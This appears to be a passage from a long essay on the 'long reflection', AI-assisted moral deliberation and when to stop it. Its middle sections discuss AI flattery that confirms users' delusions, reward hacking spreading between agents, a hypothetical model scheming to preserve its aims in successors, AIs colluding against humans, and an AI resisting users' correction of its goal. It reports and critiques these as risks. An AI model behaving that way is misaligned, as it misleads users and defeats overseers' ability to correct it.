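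Luskin and colleagues compare the groups' opinions with "full-consideration" attitudes, which people would hold if they had unlimited information and thought about it without limit. CEV is supposed to find something very similar, and the researchers admit that nobody knows what these attitudes are. They suggest that the polls partly undid the one-sided influence of people's usual friends and news. That may be right, but moving towards the middle is not always an improvement. In 1800, a careful discussion of slavery that moved everyone towards the middle would have moved the abolitionists the wrong way.

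Variety is also hard to maintain for centuries because people tend to copy the majority. In *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, Vallinder gives the example of someone who checks five websites before buying headphones and finds that three recommend the same pair. If such shoppers buy that pair more than 60 per cent of the time, they are giving the majority extra weight. Copying like this is often sensible, and models suggest that it also creates lasting differences between groups.

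Conformity can produce a consensus quickly. Suppose 60 per cent of a large population holds some view, and in each round everybody asks three random people and adopts their majority opinion. Support for the view rises to 65 per cent after one round, 80 per cent after three and 99.8 per cent after six. Because a consensus can form this way without anyone considering an argument, convergence during a long reflection would be weak evidence that people had found the right answer.

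### How contagious real ideologies have been

High-control groups closely manage what their members hear, whom they see and how they spend their days, so they are a natural place to look for something like a trap. In the 1970s, critics accused the Unification Church of brainwashing its recruits. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied its recruitment in Britain and reported in 1984 that about nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops did not join. Most of those who joined left within about two years.

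People who spent days at a workshop had considered the church's teaching and were probably more open to it than most, yet far fewer than half adopted it permanently. The memo defines virality separately for each person, so the teaching may still have been viral for a few of them. These differences between people limit the damage in an ordinary population, because most don't adopt the teaching, but in a community of copies of one person it might attract nobody or almost everybody.

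The spread of the major religions also looks slower when measured against the memo's definition. Vallinder cites the sociologist Rodney Stark's estimate that the number of Christians grew from about 1,000 in AD 40 to 34 million in AD 350, or about 40 per cent a decade. If each Christian had explained the faith to one new person a year and permanently converted half of them, the church would have reached 34 million in about 26 years instead of 310.

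Much of that growth came from survival and births rather than persuasion. Stark argues that Christians survived two plagues at higher rates because they looked after one another, and that they had more children, partly because they banned the killing of newborn girls. The size of a religion today is therefore poor evidence of how many people would convert just from considering it. This objection does not remove the author's worry about deliberately designed ideas, because their designers could test them on simulated people, which early Christians could not do.

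Ideas can also spread quickly and ruin the people who believe them. Jan Kulveit's *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* gives an example from southern Africa. In 1856, a young Xhosa woman named Nongqawuse had a vision that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return with better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death. The survivors had to ask the British for help.

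Kulveit says that nobody believes the prophecy now because the belief died with the community it destroyed, like a virus that kills its hosts too quickly to spread. He argues that if ideas could also spread from one AI to another, they could survive no matter how much they harmed humans, just as a virus that lives mainly in one species can be deadly to another. His examples of such ideas include ideologies that claim to have solved morality and ask people to give up their resources for something fairly random.

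One commenter pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa, and objected that most ideas already spread without help from the Xhosa but have not evolved to destroy them. Someone replied that such ideas would have no particular tendency to harm the Xhosa. That makes Kulveit's claim less alarming than it first sounds, but there is still nothing to stop an idea that happens to be harmful.

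A long reflection could remove this limit without any AI culture. If everyone were safe and well fed, believers in a similar prophecy would not starve, so they could go on believing it and teaching it to their children for thousands of years.

### Whether competition keeps thinking honest

Christiano would like to shield deliberation from competition. By competition he means activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, which favour the people and ideologies that are best at winning. Two rivals, Alice and Bob, could agree to stop competing while they worked out what they wanted, but they would have to halt even economic growth that might give one of them an advantage later. He prefers to separate deliberation from competition by having AI systems earn money for Alice and Bob and protect them while they think. Alice and Bob would then tell the AIs what to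 do with the resources, and their conclusions would not depend on who had been winning.

Persuasion is hard to handle in this plan because Alice and Bob need to learn from each other, but each also has a reason to mislead the other. They might even rush to become smarter to manipulate each other better. They could deliberate separately for a very long time, but when they met again, neither would know whether the other had become an enemy. Christiano expects handling persuasion to be messy and wishes he had a better answer.

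Christiano also worries about what people would do if they could never lose their resources. Alice might decide never to think seriously about how to use hers. Bob's community might have such bad habits of reasoning that it keeps reaching insane conclusions. Charlie might be careless enough to drive himself mad. At present, such people tend to lose out to more sensible ones. Christiano finds it a bit scary to imagine that everyone else could only wait for them to become more sensible, though on balance he still favours the separation.

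Dai asked whether deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. In his view, today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to live better. Without that pressure, standards might drift as fashions in clothing do, since people choose many of their beliefs partly to show what kind of person they are. He also wondered what would happen to the motive to think. People argue partly to look clever or loyal and so gain allies, jobs and partners, and they might argue quite differently once AIs competed on their behalf.

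Dai thought that failures of deliberation would probably destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that easy failures, which the wisest people alive could avoid, would destroy 10 per cent, and hard ones another 10 per cent. He thought competition might prevent up to half of the easy failures but few of the hard ones. By his figures, shielding people from competition would lose at most about 5 per cent of the future's potential value.

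They disagree mainly about how likely people are to recover from bad ideas. Christiano saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread, and thought that threats of violence and insecure property were essential to many of the bad cases. He guessed that Dai might expect more backsliding in a safe and comfortable world, perhaps because he thought communist China changed course only when it was failing at practical problems, but Christiano saw little evidence for that either. Dai replied that direct evidence of permanent backsliding would be hard to find, but that he was already seeing severe backsliding around him. Someone he had trusted with much of his money had recently feared for his life because he was about to get a Covid vaccine. Dai asked what made Christiano so sure that nearly everyone would eventually give up their bad ideas.

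Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, applies a similar argument to MacAskill's proposal. Ideas spread partly because they help the people who hold them survive and prosper. They also spread because they are fun to believe, make believers look good, help believers demand resources together, or help them shame anyone who disagrees. If a long reflection ended war, limited populations and kept everyone on Earth, an idea's effect on survival and prosperity would matter much less, but the other reasons it spreads would remain. People would still try to choose ideas on their merits, but Larks expects the less rational influences to outweigh those efforts.

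Larks cites universities, which exist to pursue truth, as a warning. A scholar's career depends on what other scholars think, and Larks believes this has left universities more open to ideological fashions than businesses, which lose money when they are wrong. Larks also expects that if the economy stops growing, people will compete harder over existing wealth and use moral arguments to claim it. People who want a larger share decide that they deserve it before they start making the argument.

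Ord's version of the long reflection avoids part of this criticism, since it would let most technology and ordinary economic life continue. Larks acknowledges a more careful version might escape the objection, but thinks future generations could well choose the harsh one. Larks would prefer people to reflect while the economy grows and humanity settles other galaxies, which would mean taking some of the irreversible steps that Ord wants to postpone.

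Competition also doesn't reliably favour good values. Vallinder describes how farming led people to accept more hierarchy, and how societies that used the plough developed more unequal roles for men and women. Those values may have helped farming societies succeed, but they are not obviously better. The Christian growth figures illustrate the same problem, because a group can outgrow its neighbours by having more children whether or not its beliefs are true. Competition would eliminate another cattle-killing prophecy, but it might favour a harmful idea that made its followers hard-working, fertile and keen to convert others.

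Even so, competition between groups may expose a useless norm when discussion within a group cannot. Vallinder cites models in which members sustain a norm by punishing anyone who breaks it. The same punishment can sustain any equally burdensome behaviour, including behaviour that benefits nobody. Such a group may have no internal reason to drop a useless norm, but another group without it can do better, and people can see that it does.

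That doesn't require war. Some historians credit Europe's scientific progress partly to its division into many states that shared Latin and a common intellectual life. A thinker persecuted in one state could move to another, and scholars across the continent could still read their work. Christiano suggests something similar for a world where deliberation is mostly protected, with states competing to be good places to live. He would also consider temporarily restricting people until they had shown reasonable competence.

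Larks doubts that migration shows which society is better. Suppose people keep moving from a society with many children to a slightly happier one with none. Counting migrants makes the second look better, though it could not last without the first. Larks thinks practical work helps in another way. Engineering rewards people for following an argument carefully and accepting that they were wrong, and Larks thinks they can use the same habits in moral philosophy. A protected society could keep plenty of work like that. But building a bridge only tests whether its engineers understood the load, so engineers who had accepted a harmful idea could still build excellent bridges.

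## Whether AI should assist the reflection or do it

In Christiano's plan, AI systems earn money for Alice and Bob and protect them, while Alice and Bob do all the thinking. That division of labour looks odd if Dai is right about how bad people are at philosophy. If AIs become better at it than Alice, she could ask them for advice or leave the thinking to them. Their advice might change what she wants in ways she would not have endorsed. If she leaves the thinking to them, she has to hope that their own values stay good while they do it.

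### Before superintelligence or after it

Ord wants humanity to reflect before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he calls for a moratorium rather than a "pause". Development resumes by default after a pause, whereas a moratorium lasts until society finds a compelling case for ending it. He thinks building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it. He doesn't yet know where to set the limit, but his options include a ceiling on capabilities, a cap on yearly gains, and a cap on the computing power that companies use to have AI improve AI. AI within the limit would presumably stay available, so people could still use it extensively to help them reflect.

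Dai also wants to wait, but in *The Long (Self-)Correction* he complains that calls for an AI pause don't explain what the pause is for. If the pause is for making AI safer, the people who build and oversee the AI will still have the same flaws when it ends. He doesn't expect weaker AI to solve this, and he lists "Tool AI" (an instrument without goals of its own) and "Scientist AI" (which would explain the world without acting in it) among the partial solutions that people trust too much. He also rejects the idea that everything will be fine once aligned AIs sincerely help people think, or think for them.

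Yet Dai has never ruled out AI philosophers in principle. In 2018 he suggested that AI might be an opportunity to move power from humans, who are probably unsafe, to new minds designed from the start to be safe. He most liked the idea of working out what doing philosophy consists of and programming an AI to do it, so that the AI could find out what is good. He was pessimistic that anyone would manage this before somebody built a dangerous AI.

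In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill starts from the race to superintelligence and asks what people should aim for as it arrives. His answer is a viatopia, a stage that society passes through while "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to the high ground that lost travellers seek so they can survey the terrain. He contrasts this with designing a utopia, which every generation has got wrong, and with fixing the most urgent problem each time, which gives no guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

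The long reflection is one proposal for what a viatopia could look like, and MacAskill now allows that there may be others. His provisional list of conditions for a viatopia includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, keeping many futures open, helping people reflect on their values, and arranging collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. That last condition would be a large achievement, because ideas spread for many reasons besides the quality of the arguments for them. MacAskill doesn't say in the essay how much of the reflection AIs should do.

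Ord and MacAskill could both get what they want, since a moratorium might be a good way to reach a viatopia. The practical difference is that if superintelligence comes first, Ord's plan would have failed at an early step, while MacAskill's conditions would still apply.

### The case for handing over the decisions

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that AIs should make most high-stakes decisions and change their values when they encounter good moral arguments. The blogger reasons that evolution gave humans limited virtue, while designers can aim to give AIs as much as they like. AIs could also be far more intelligent than people, and quick enough to handle events that no human could follow. Bentham's Bulldog does not think Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is coherent enough to be president, but suspects that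 if it were, its decisions would generally be preferable to those of most presidents.

People could instead take advice from wise AIs and keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog thinks this would be like giving a beginner a veto over chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. People might also ignore the advice. Hardly anyone changes their life after concluding that eating meat is wrong, and an AI that urged them to take the suffering of wild animals seriously would probably fail to persuade them. People first correct the errors they least mind correcting, so the errors left for an AI to point out will tend to be the ones they are most attached to.

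The author guesses that a world run on a fair compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that a world nobody steered by moral views would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1 per cent of the best. These guesses explain why somebody might accept a considerable risk in handing over to AIs. The author would also let humans keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, and let the AIs decide what to do with the rest.

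Before the handover, the AIs would need to be free of hidden aims, good at philosophy, consistent in their preferences, unwilling to lock in their present values, and already successful at smaller jobs such as running a company. If the handover happened early, a legal process should allow humans to take power back.

The condition about philosophy is hard to check. We know that Carlsen is better at chess than a beginner because he wins, but moral philosophy has no wins that onlookers can verify. The proposal is to ask professional philosophers whether the AIs are better than the best humans. Those philosophers are split almost evenly among virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism, and their verdicts on trolley problems depend on which case they read first. They could certainly recognise a clever argument. But the AIs are also meant to hold some moral views that no human holds, and an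 AI whose values had gone wrong would also hold such views.

Once people are sure of the AI's ability, the author would ask it whether something is a real moral truth or merely something it likes. This approach depends entirely on the earlier test of that ability. Ordinary Joe was in the same position with galaxy Joe, but he had the advantage that galaxy Joe had once been him.

At least one AI company has already written something like extrapolation into its plans. In a passage the essay quotes, Anthropic hopes that Claude will be good according to a "true, universal ethics", if there is one. Failing that, Claude should follow whatever consensus would emerge if humanity's moral traditions developed in ways their adherents endorsed. If there is no such consensus, it should follow the ideals in Anthropic's own document, as people committed to those ideals would refine them. This is indirect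 normativity with two fallbacks, and like Yudkowsky's formula, it doesn't specify how long the refining should last.

### Whether AI can learn to do philosophy well

Another essay from Forethought, *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives a reason for optimism. Once there are huge numbers of capable AIs, physical experiments will hold up much of science, but philosophy doesn't need them, so it might move faster. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect AI tools to speed up philosophical progress and think the effect could be comparable to that of the invention of writing.

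One optimist, writing in an online discussion with Dai's views in mind, imagines an assistant with no philosophical opinions it wants to act on. When asked a question, it lays out every serious view, the main objections to each, the replies to those objections, and the objections to the replies. This would help a lot with questions where people have overlooked an option. People would still choose among the views themselves, but the assistant would decide which objections count as serious.

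Ethics also lacks experiments that could show somebody is wrong. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord points out that AI's recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a system can attempt a problem many times, check each answer and learn from what worked. He thinks almost everything else lacks such a check. An AI that learned to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first. The café's accounts would at least eventually show whether it made money, but a trainer who wants an AI to improve at ethics has no comparable result to reward, and the obvious candidate is whatever human judges find convincing.

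Ord thinks present models already suffer from this. He finds talking to them useful and compares it to discussing an unfamiliar subject with a good researcher over a beer, but he expects at least one blatant error an hour and others that only a specialist would catch. In his view, they work out what a user will find convincing and write the equivalent of a persuasive essay, which he regards as adversarial. He would prefer an AI that set out the facts and pointed to the worst weaknesses in its own argument.

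He also notes that a researcher who delegates a four-hour task misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it. That loss may not matter much when only the result is needed, but people may have to do some of their moral thinking themselves to accept its conclusions. A note from an earlier self would not have stopped Fred from hating Steve, and an AI's advice might not either.

### How a loyal AI could corrupt the people it serves

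In 2018 Dai argued that an AI could damage human values while doing its best to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be more reliable. An AI might give people so much power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up, or invent games they couldn't stop playing. While trying to discover what someone most wanted, it could accidentally find options that made their judgement fail. If they asked it for help with ethics, it might produce an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

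Some of this would happen without AI, because people invent addictive things anyway. Dai worried that AI would speed up such inventions more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them. He imagined a world without nuclear weapons, in which somebody builds an obedient AI that is brilliant at designing them and only slightly better than humans at everything else. Everyone would prefer that nobody had such weapons, but if several nations have the AI, they will probably all end up with them, even if the AI does only what its users ask. An AI that was far better at engineering than at ethics could likewise confront people with new moral choices faster than it helped them to choose.

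Another safety researcher thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it looked, because people whose quick reactions may be useless in strange situations can also reason step by step and notice when they don't understand something. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but said that they sometimes err in the same direction, and that one can be so confident that it overrides the other. He thought cults, conspiracy theories and Nazism might be cases where other humans had exploited flaws in both, and he did not expect these checks to hold against something much better at finding weaknesses.

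Someone else trusted gut feelings more than reflection, because a grand theory can lead people to endorse killing a whole class of people even though it feels wrong. Dai replied with a case in which gut feelings give no guidance. A player discovers that a game on a very powerful computer has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Switching the game off might be wrong, but leaving it on might waste resources that could do much more good elsewhere. Dai admitted that reflection often goes wrong but saw no alternative to getting better at it, with AI's help if possible.

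He also worried about people deliberately using AI to change other people's values. Manipulation is easy to practise because the manipulator can measure success by whether the target accepts the new value. Training a defender is much harder, since nobody knows how to mark the boundary between manipulation and useful discussion. A person could refuse all outside contact, but would then lose most of what helps people improve.

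Dai proposed an AI whose final goal was whatever a group of idealised humans would settle on in a safe simulation. In the meantime, it would learn from real people as a practical shortcut. If they became corrupted, it could eventually stop relying on them and work out the idealised group's wishes directly. This protects the goal from corrupted users, but Dai accepted that the AI would have to resist real people's attempts to change its final goal. Those people could then not correct a mistake in the goal itself, such as a badly chosen group. I expect most people would find that frightening, and when an AI is confident that its users have gone wrong, outside observers can't tell whether it is right.

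### How far AI already moves people

Conversations with AI can already shift political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the minds of nearly 77,000 people in Britain on political issues. A conversation moved opinion more than a short written message did, and roughly two-fifths of the effect remained a month later.

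Bentham's Bulldog expects people to ignore an AI's moral advice. If conversations like these can also change what people do, advice might work better than the author fears, and the case for taking the decision away from them is weaker. But the same persuasive skill would work for bad advice, and an AI could use it to get people to approve a handover or never reverse one.

The effect over years depends on how fast each shift in opinion fades. Suppose somebody uses a chatbot mainly for recipes and spreadsheets, and it secretly shifts their view of some policy by half a point a month on a 100-point scale. If the shifts never faded, they would add up to 6 points in a year and 60 in ten. If 40 per cent of the accumulated shift remained from one month to the next, the total would level off at less than 1 point, however long the chatbot continued.

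Someone who reflects with an AI's help is in a different position, because they constantly bring up their values and want to hear arguments about them. Suppose one open conversation moves them by 10 points. If they never have another, the shift will shrink to 4 points after a month and almost to zero after six months.

If they have such a conversation every month, however, they will end up fluctuating between about 7 and 17 points from where they began. This calculation assumes that each conversation shifts them as much as the last, which is surely too simple. Still, a person who consults the same adviser regularly for years never gives the effect time to wear off.

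Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that a short conversation with an AI about the evidence reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and that the reduction had not faded two months later. The AI was correcting a factual error, as when someone tells Fred which box holds the diamond. In the experiments on political opinions, by contrast, the methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate.

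An AI can also lead someone astray by agreeing with them. In 2025 Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 scripted conversations in which a simulated user gradually develops a delusion, and ran them on eight language models. The models averaged 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 2 for how far they confirmed the delusion. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never steered the user towards safety or help. Newer models may do better, and scripted conversations don't measure how often real users come to harm.

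Better information may not be enough to prevent this. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues showed in a mathematical model published in 2026 that a flattering chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user to a false belief. This could happen when the user knew that the chatbot might be flattering them. It could also happen when the chatbot could state only true things, because it could still choose which ones to mention. Someone who asks an AI for considerations relevant to their values relies on it to make that choice.

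Models also flatter users on moral questions. Cheng and colleagues found in 2025 that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, a flattering model left participants surer that they had been right in a personal conflict and less willing to make amends. Participants also rated the flattering model's answers as better and trusted it more.

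If people and AIs live together for decades, it may become hard to tell how much influence the AIs have had. To respect people's own values, an AI would have to estimate what those values would have been without any AI, and that estimate would become more speculative each year as the real world moved further from one without AI.

### Whether AI deliberators keep their own values

An AI that reflects by itself has no one to flatter, and people can run it many times from the same starting point. They can also read its reasoning, as long as it thinks in ordinary language. Ord thinks we are extraordinarily lucky to have reasoning we can read, and that research that gave this up to make AIs more capable might be among the most harmful ever done. So far, though, the evidence on how AIs behave when left to think together isn't very reassuring.

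In May 2025 Anthropic reported that when two copies of its model Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no task, nearly all the conversations turned to consciousness and the copies' own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to gratitude and cosmic unity, and some ended in emoji or near silence. Even in tests where a model had a specific task, about 13 per cent of the conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to do this.

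This closely resembles the drowsy contentment in Armstrong's account of processes that stop for the wrong reason. A designer who waited for the copies to agree and run out of things to say would have got a result quickly. However, a conversation about cosmic unity doesn't prove that a model's values have changed, and two copies with nothing to do are not much like a group working on a task. Asking the copies the same moral questions before and after the conversation would be more informative.

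Keshmirian and colleagues did something closer to this in 2025 with six language models. Each model judged moral dilemmas alone and then in discussions among two or three agents. When the dilemma involved directly harming one person to benefit others, every model found the harm more acceptable in a group. Human groups show a similar shift. As in the human experiments on reflection, the judgments changed but did not clearly improve.

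Framing effects also influence AIs. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that several language models preferred inaction to action more strongly than people did when either could cause harm. Most also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change when someone reworded the question. Those models are now old, but the test is easy to repeat on newer ones. Unlike with a human philosopher, anyone who proposed an AI as a moral deliberator could first test it on thousands of question orders and wordings.

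Bad habits can also spread from one AI to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, published by Sumer Vaid in November 2026, reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they went on to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

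Bentham's Bulldog would guard against one company building its own interests into the AI by requiring the leading AIs from several companies to agree on a plan before anyone gives them power. But if the AIs learned from much the same text and from judges with the same weaknesses, they may share errors, as copies of one person do. Bentham's Bulldog would have investigators look for collusion, but AIs that share an error could agree on a flawed plan without colluding.

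An AI may also pass on its values when it helps design the next model. Ord gives the example of a future GPT-8 that schemes to preserve its aims in GPT-9, so that one bad model compromises every later one. An honest AI whose values had drifted could also pass them on, with good intentions, and resetting the later model would restore the drifted values.

Putting AIs in charge might be a mistake even if they reasoned perfectly. Suppose that any mind that reflects for long enough concludes that it should value only its own interests, and that it should cooperate with other powerful minds because doing so serves those interests. AIs that had taken over from humans would then cooperate with one another and leave humans out, since humans would no longer have anything to offer them. If humans had kept power and reached the same conclusion, they would have been among the powerful minds that cooperated.

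## How long to reflect and how to tell when to stop

Whether humans or AIs do the reflecting, somebody has to decide how long it should last. This is hard because longer reflection leaves more time for both learning and corruption. A simple model illustrates the tradeoff, though all its rates are invented.

### A model of the best length

Suppose the deliberators learn at a steady rate k, so that after t years they have learned a share 1 − e^(−kt) of what there is to learn. Lasting corruption strikes at a rate h, and a corrupted answer is worth nothing. The chance that the deliberators are still sound after t years is e^(−ht). On a scale from 0 to 1, the expected quality of their answer is

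(1 − e^(−kt)) · e^(−ht)

The deliberators learn most in the early years, and later they run the same yearly risk for smaller gains. They should stop when the proportional improvement from another year falls to the yearly chance of ruining the answer, which happens at t = ln(1 + k/h)/k.

With k at 0.1 and h at 0.01 a year, the best length is 24 years and the quality is 0.72. Suppose that resets undo nine captures in ten, which cuts h to 0.001, but also lower the learning rate k to 0.08 because notes lose some of what was learned. The best length then rises to 55 years and the quality to 0.93. If h is zero, every extra year helps a little, so the deliberators should never stop.

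| Years of reflection | Quality without resets | Quality with resets | Quality if nothing corrupts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 24 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 55 | 0.57 | 0.93 | Over 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | Over 0.99 |
| 1,000 | Almost 0 | 0.37 | Practically 1 |

Ord would reject the assumption that h is constant. He wants humanity to remove the worst traps first and expects people to learn to avoid the rest as they go, so the risk should fall over time. How long to deliberate then depends on how fast it falls. In the example without resets, the amount left to learn halves about every seven years. If the risk starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every three and a half years, the deliberators should never stop, and the quality approaches 0.95. If it halves only every 14 years, they should stop after 46 years. So unless the risk is practically zero from the start, the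 case for reflecting as long as it takes depends on people getting better at avoiding corruption faster than they run out of things to learn.

Those who think reflection leads values astray can object to the learning curve's assumption that there is a fixed answer to approach. Carlsmith doubts that there is one. Each of Armstrong's seven selves would also have reported that he was learning, up to the decision to destroy all life.

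Supporters of stages and resets accept the shape of the curve but think designers can choose a lower h. The assumption that resets undo nine in ten captures is too generous, because resets do little against an idea that persuades nearly every fresh copy. If resets undid only half the captures, the best quality would be 0.79. If they undid none and still slowed learning, it would be 0.68, which is worse than having no resets.

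Faster thinking would shorten the reflection but not necessarily make its answer safer. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *For A Deep Reflection* that something like a long reflection need not take long, because AIs could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. But deliberators who think a hundred times faster may also meet a hundred times as many persuasive bad ideas each year. If k and h both rise a hundredfold, the best length drops from 24 years to about three months, so humanity would lose fewer galaxies to the delay, but the quality stays at 0.72.

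*When More Is Less* reports a curve of this shape in language models, which become more accurate as their written reasoning gets longer, up to a point, and then less accurate. The best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. The researchers could find the peak because they could check the models' answers, but nobody can check answers to the question of what humanity should value.

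### Signs that it is time to stop

Since nobody can measure k or h for moral reflection, the people in charge would have to stop on some sign they can observe.

| When to stop | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The deliberators are satisfied | Doubts they still feel | Fatigue or contentment that feels like an answer |
| Separate runs agree | Luck, such as the order of reading | Mistakes that every run shares |
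| A fixed term ends | Nothing, though it prevents an endless reflection | Unfinished work, and corruption that came early |
| The people who started it approve | Results that horrify them | Flaws they cannot see, and the merits of results they reject |
| A last judge raises no veto | Gross failures, before anyone acts on them | Flaws the judge shares or does not understand |

Asking the deliberators whether they are satisfied is a simple stopping rule, but it is the kind of local rule Armstrong warned about, since it ignores where they began. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes several ways this could fail. Deliberators in a strange setting with too many options might lock in some values on impulse, just to finish. Someone who tried a simulation to learn how to weigh pleasure against pain might spend centuries enjoying it and forget the question.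 Others might never feel finished, because more time and information may not change what it feels like to wonder what to value.

Christiano would let the deliberation continue until we could expect it to have converged. An AI could apply this rule without knowing how the deliberators' minds work, as long as it could predict their conclusions.

Gloor could test his method of reflection directly by comparing separate runs of it. In the setting he would like for his own reflection, perhaps a mansion by a lake with a superintelligent adviser, he could simulate copies of himself who met the same ideas in a different order. One might read the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer before the LessWrong forum, and another after. If the copies ended up with very different values, that would suggest his method was unreliable. It might also mean that his values were "under-defined", so that nothing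 about him picked out one set of values as his and the copies might never agree, however long he waited.

Yudkowsky would therefore allow the search for agreement to fail. The AI could try extrapolating far enough for people's wishes to agree and, if they did not, try working in one other order. If that failed too, it would conclude that humanity did not want anything coherent. He keeps the search small because a designer who tried hundreds of procedures might eventually find one that produced agreement by luck.

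A fixed term is cruder, but the deliberators can't get around it by argument, and it would prevent the endless reflection that Hanson fears. The organisers would have to choose it with little idea of the rates. Suppose they choose 24 years in the example without resets, expecting corruption at 1 per cent a year. If the true risk is 0.1 per cent, they should have continued for 46 years, but stopping early only lowers the quality from 0.95 to 0.89. If the true risk is 10 per cent, they should have stopped after seven years, and staying for 24 lowers the quality from 0.25 to 0.08. Stopping too late does more harm here than stopping too early, which favours a short, renewable term.

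The people who started the reflection may judge badly when deciding whether to renew it, even though they are the obvious choice to decide. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who build a CEV mechanism, look at the future it would produce, and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. They would be tempted to overrule it. But if they refused to look, a fault in their program might turn their world into paperclips and nobody would notice in time. Looking is also risky because a simulated future could contain ideas that damage the mind of anyone who inspects it.

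### The last judge

Yudkowsky considered a compromise in which the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, to look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge can prevent a disaster but can't ask for a slightly different future. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing else about what the judge saw.

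The judge's job could be horribly difficult. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the future might let infants develop however their own infant minds would want, instead of growing into human adults. The judge would see weeping parents, read wise-sounding justifications from moral philosophy, and have to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this future, but he admits if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right.

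Repeated vetoes would also let people steer the outcome. Yudkowsky would allow the programmers at least three attempts, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (log₂ 3), but he thinks a team that needs many more is incompetent. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts, the version that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Suppose a judge approves every good design and one bad design in ten. Of the approved designs, 9 per cent will be bad if half of all designs are good, but 91 per cent will be bad if only one in a hundred is good. A long run of failures suggests that good designs are rare, so people should trust a later approval less.

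The judges could be extrapolated people. In a version on Arbital, the AI first extrapolates everyone's wishes. It then asks the extrapolated selves of the project's contributors whether the result is too horrible to allow. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if given unchecked power. If they reject the second result too, everything is shut down. The AI removes bargaining from the judges' reasoning, so they cannot reject a result to hold out for a better one.

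*The proposal to add a “Last Judge” to an AI* argues against relying on an extrapolated judge. The switch might not work, or reckless people who were sure of their AI's goal might remove it. Even sensible people might disable it if it kept stopping the launch and they suspected a fault while a rival team was about to launch something worse.

A deeper problem raised in the essay is that the judge may share the mistake it is supposed to catch. Suppose the designers try to extrapolate a man called Steve but misunderstand what kind of thing a human mind is, so they extrapolate something that isn't quite Steve. The resulting mind is clever enough to realize that it does not come from a human, so it feels uncomfortable overruling a human project and approves the launch. Steve himself does not object because he hasn't noticed the mistake, and the AI has no reason to object because the mistaken definitions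 are part of its goal.

Requiring the judge to approve of its own extrapolation could make matters worse, because it would favour minds that could not see what was wrong with the procedure. If the AI's goal depended on a similar procedure, those minds would be the least likely to stop it.

The essay compares last judges to seatbelts, which are useful but dangerous to a driver who thinks they make every crash harmless. A living judge would avoid the problem with Steve but, like the Greeks, might reject a good future because it shocked them.

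### Keeping the result close to present values

The exact stopping time would matter less if the result could not stray far from what people value now. Yudkowsky offers three rough measures for judging how far to trust an extrapolated wish:

- Spread is unpredictability. For instance, somebody may have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, with no way to narrow it down.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Somebody might not want a banana if they got one, but complain if they didn't.
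- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person today. At a short distance they would readily agree. At a medium distance they would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious, and Fred's change of heart about Steve belongs here. At a long distance they would find the wish "blankly incomprehensible".

The more of these a wish has, the less the AI should act on it, but Yudkowsky thinks they should weaken a wish for something to be done much faster than a wish for something to be stopped. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. That may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

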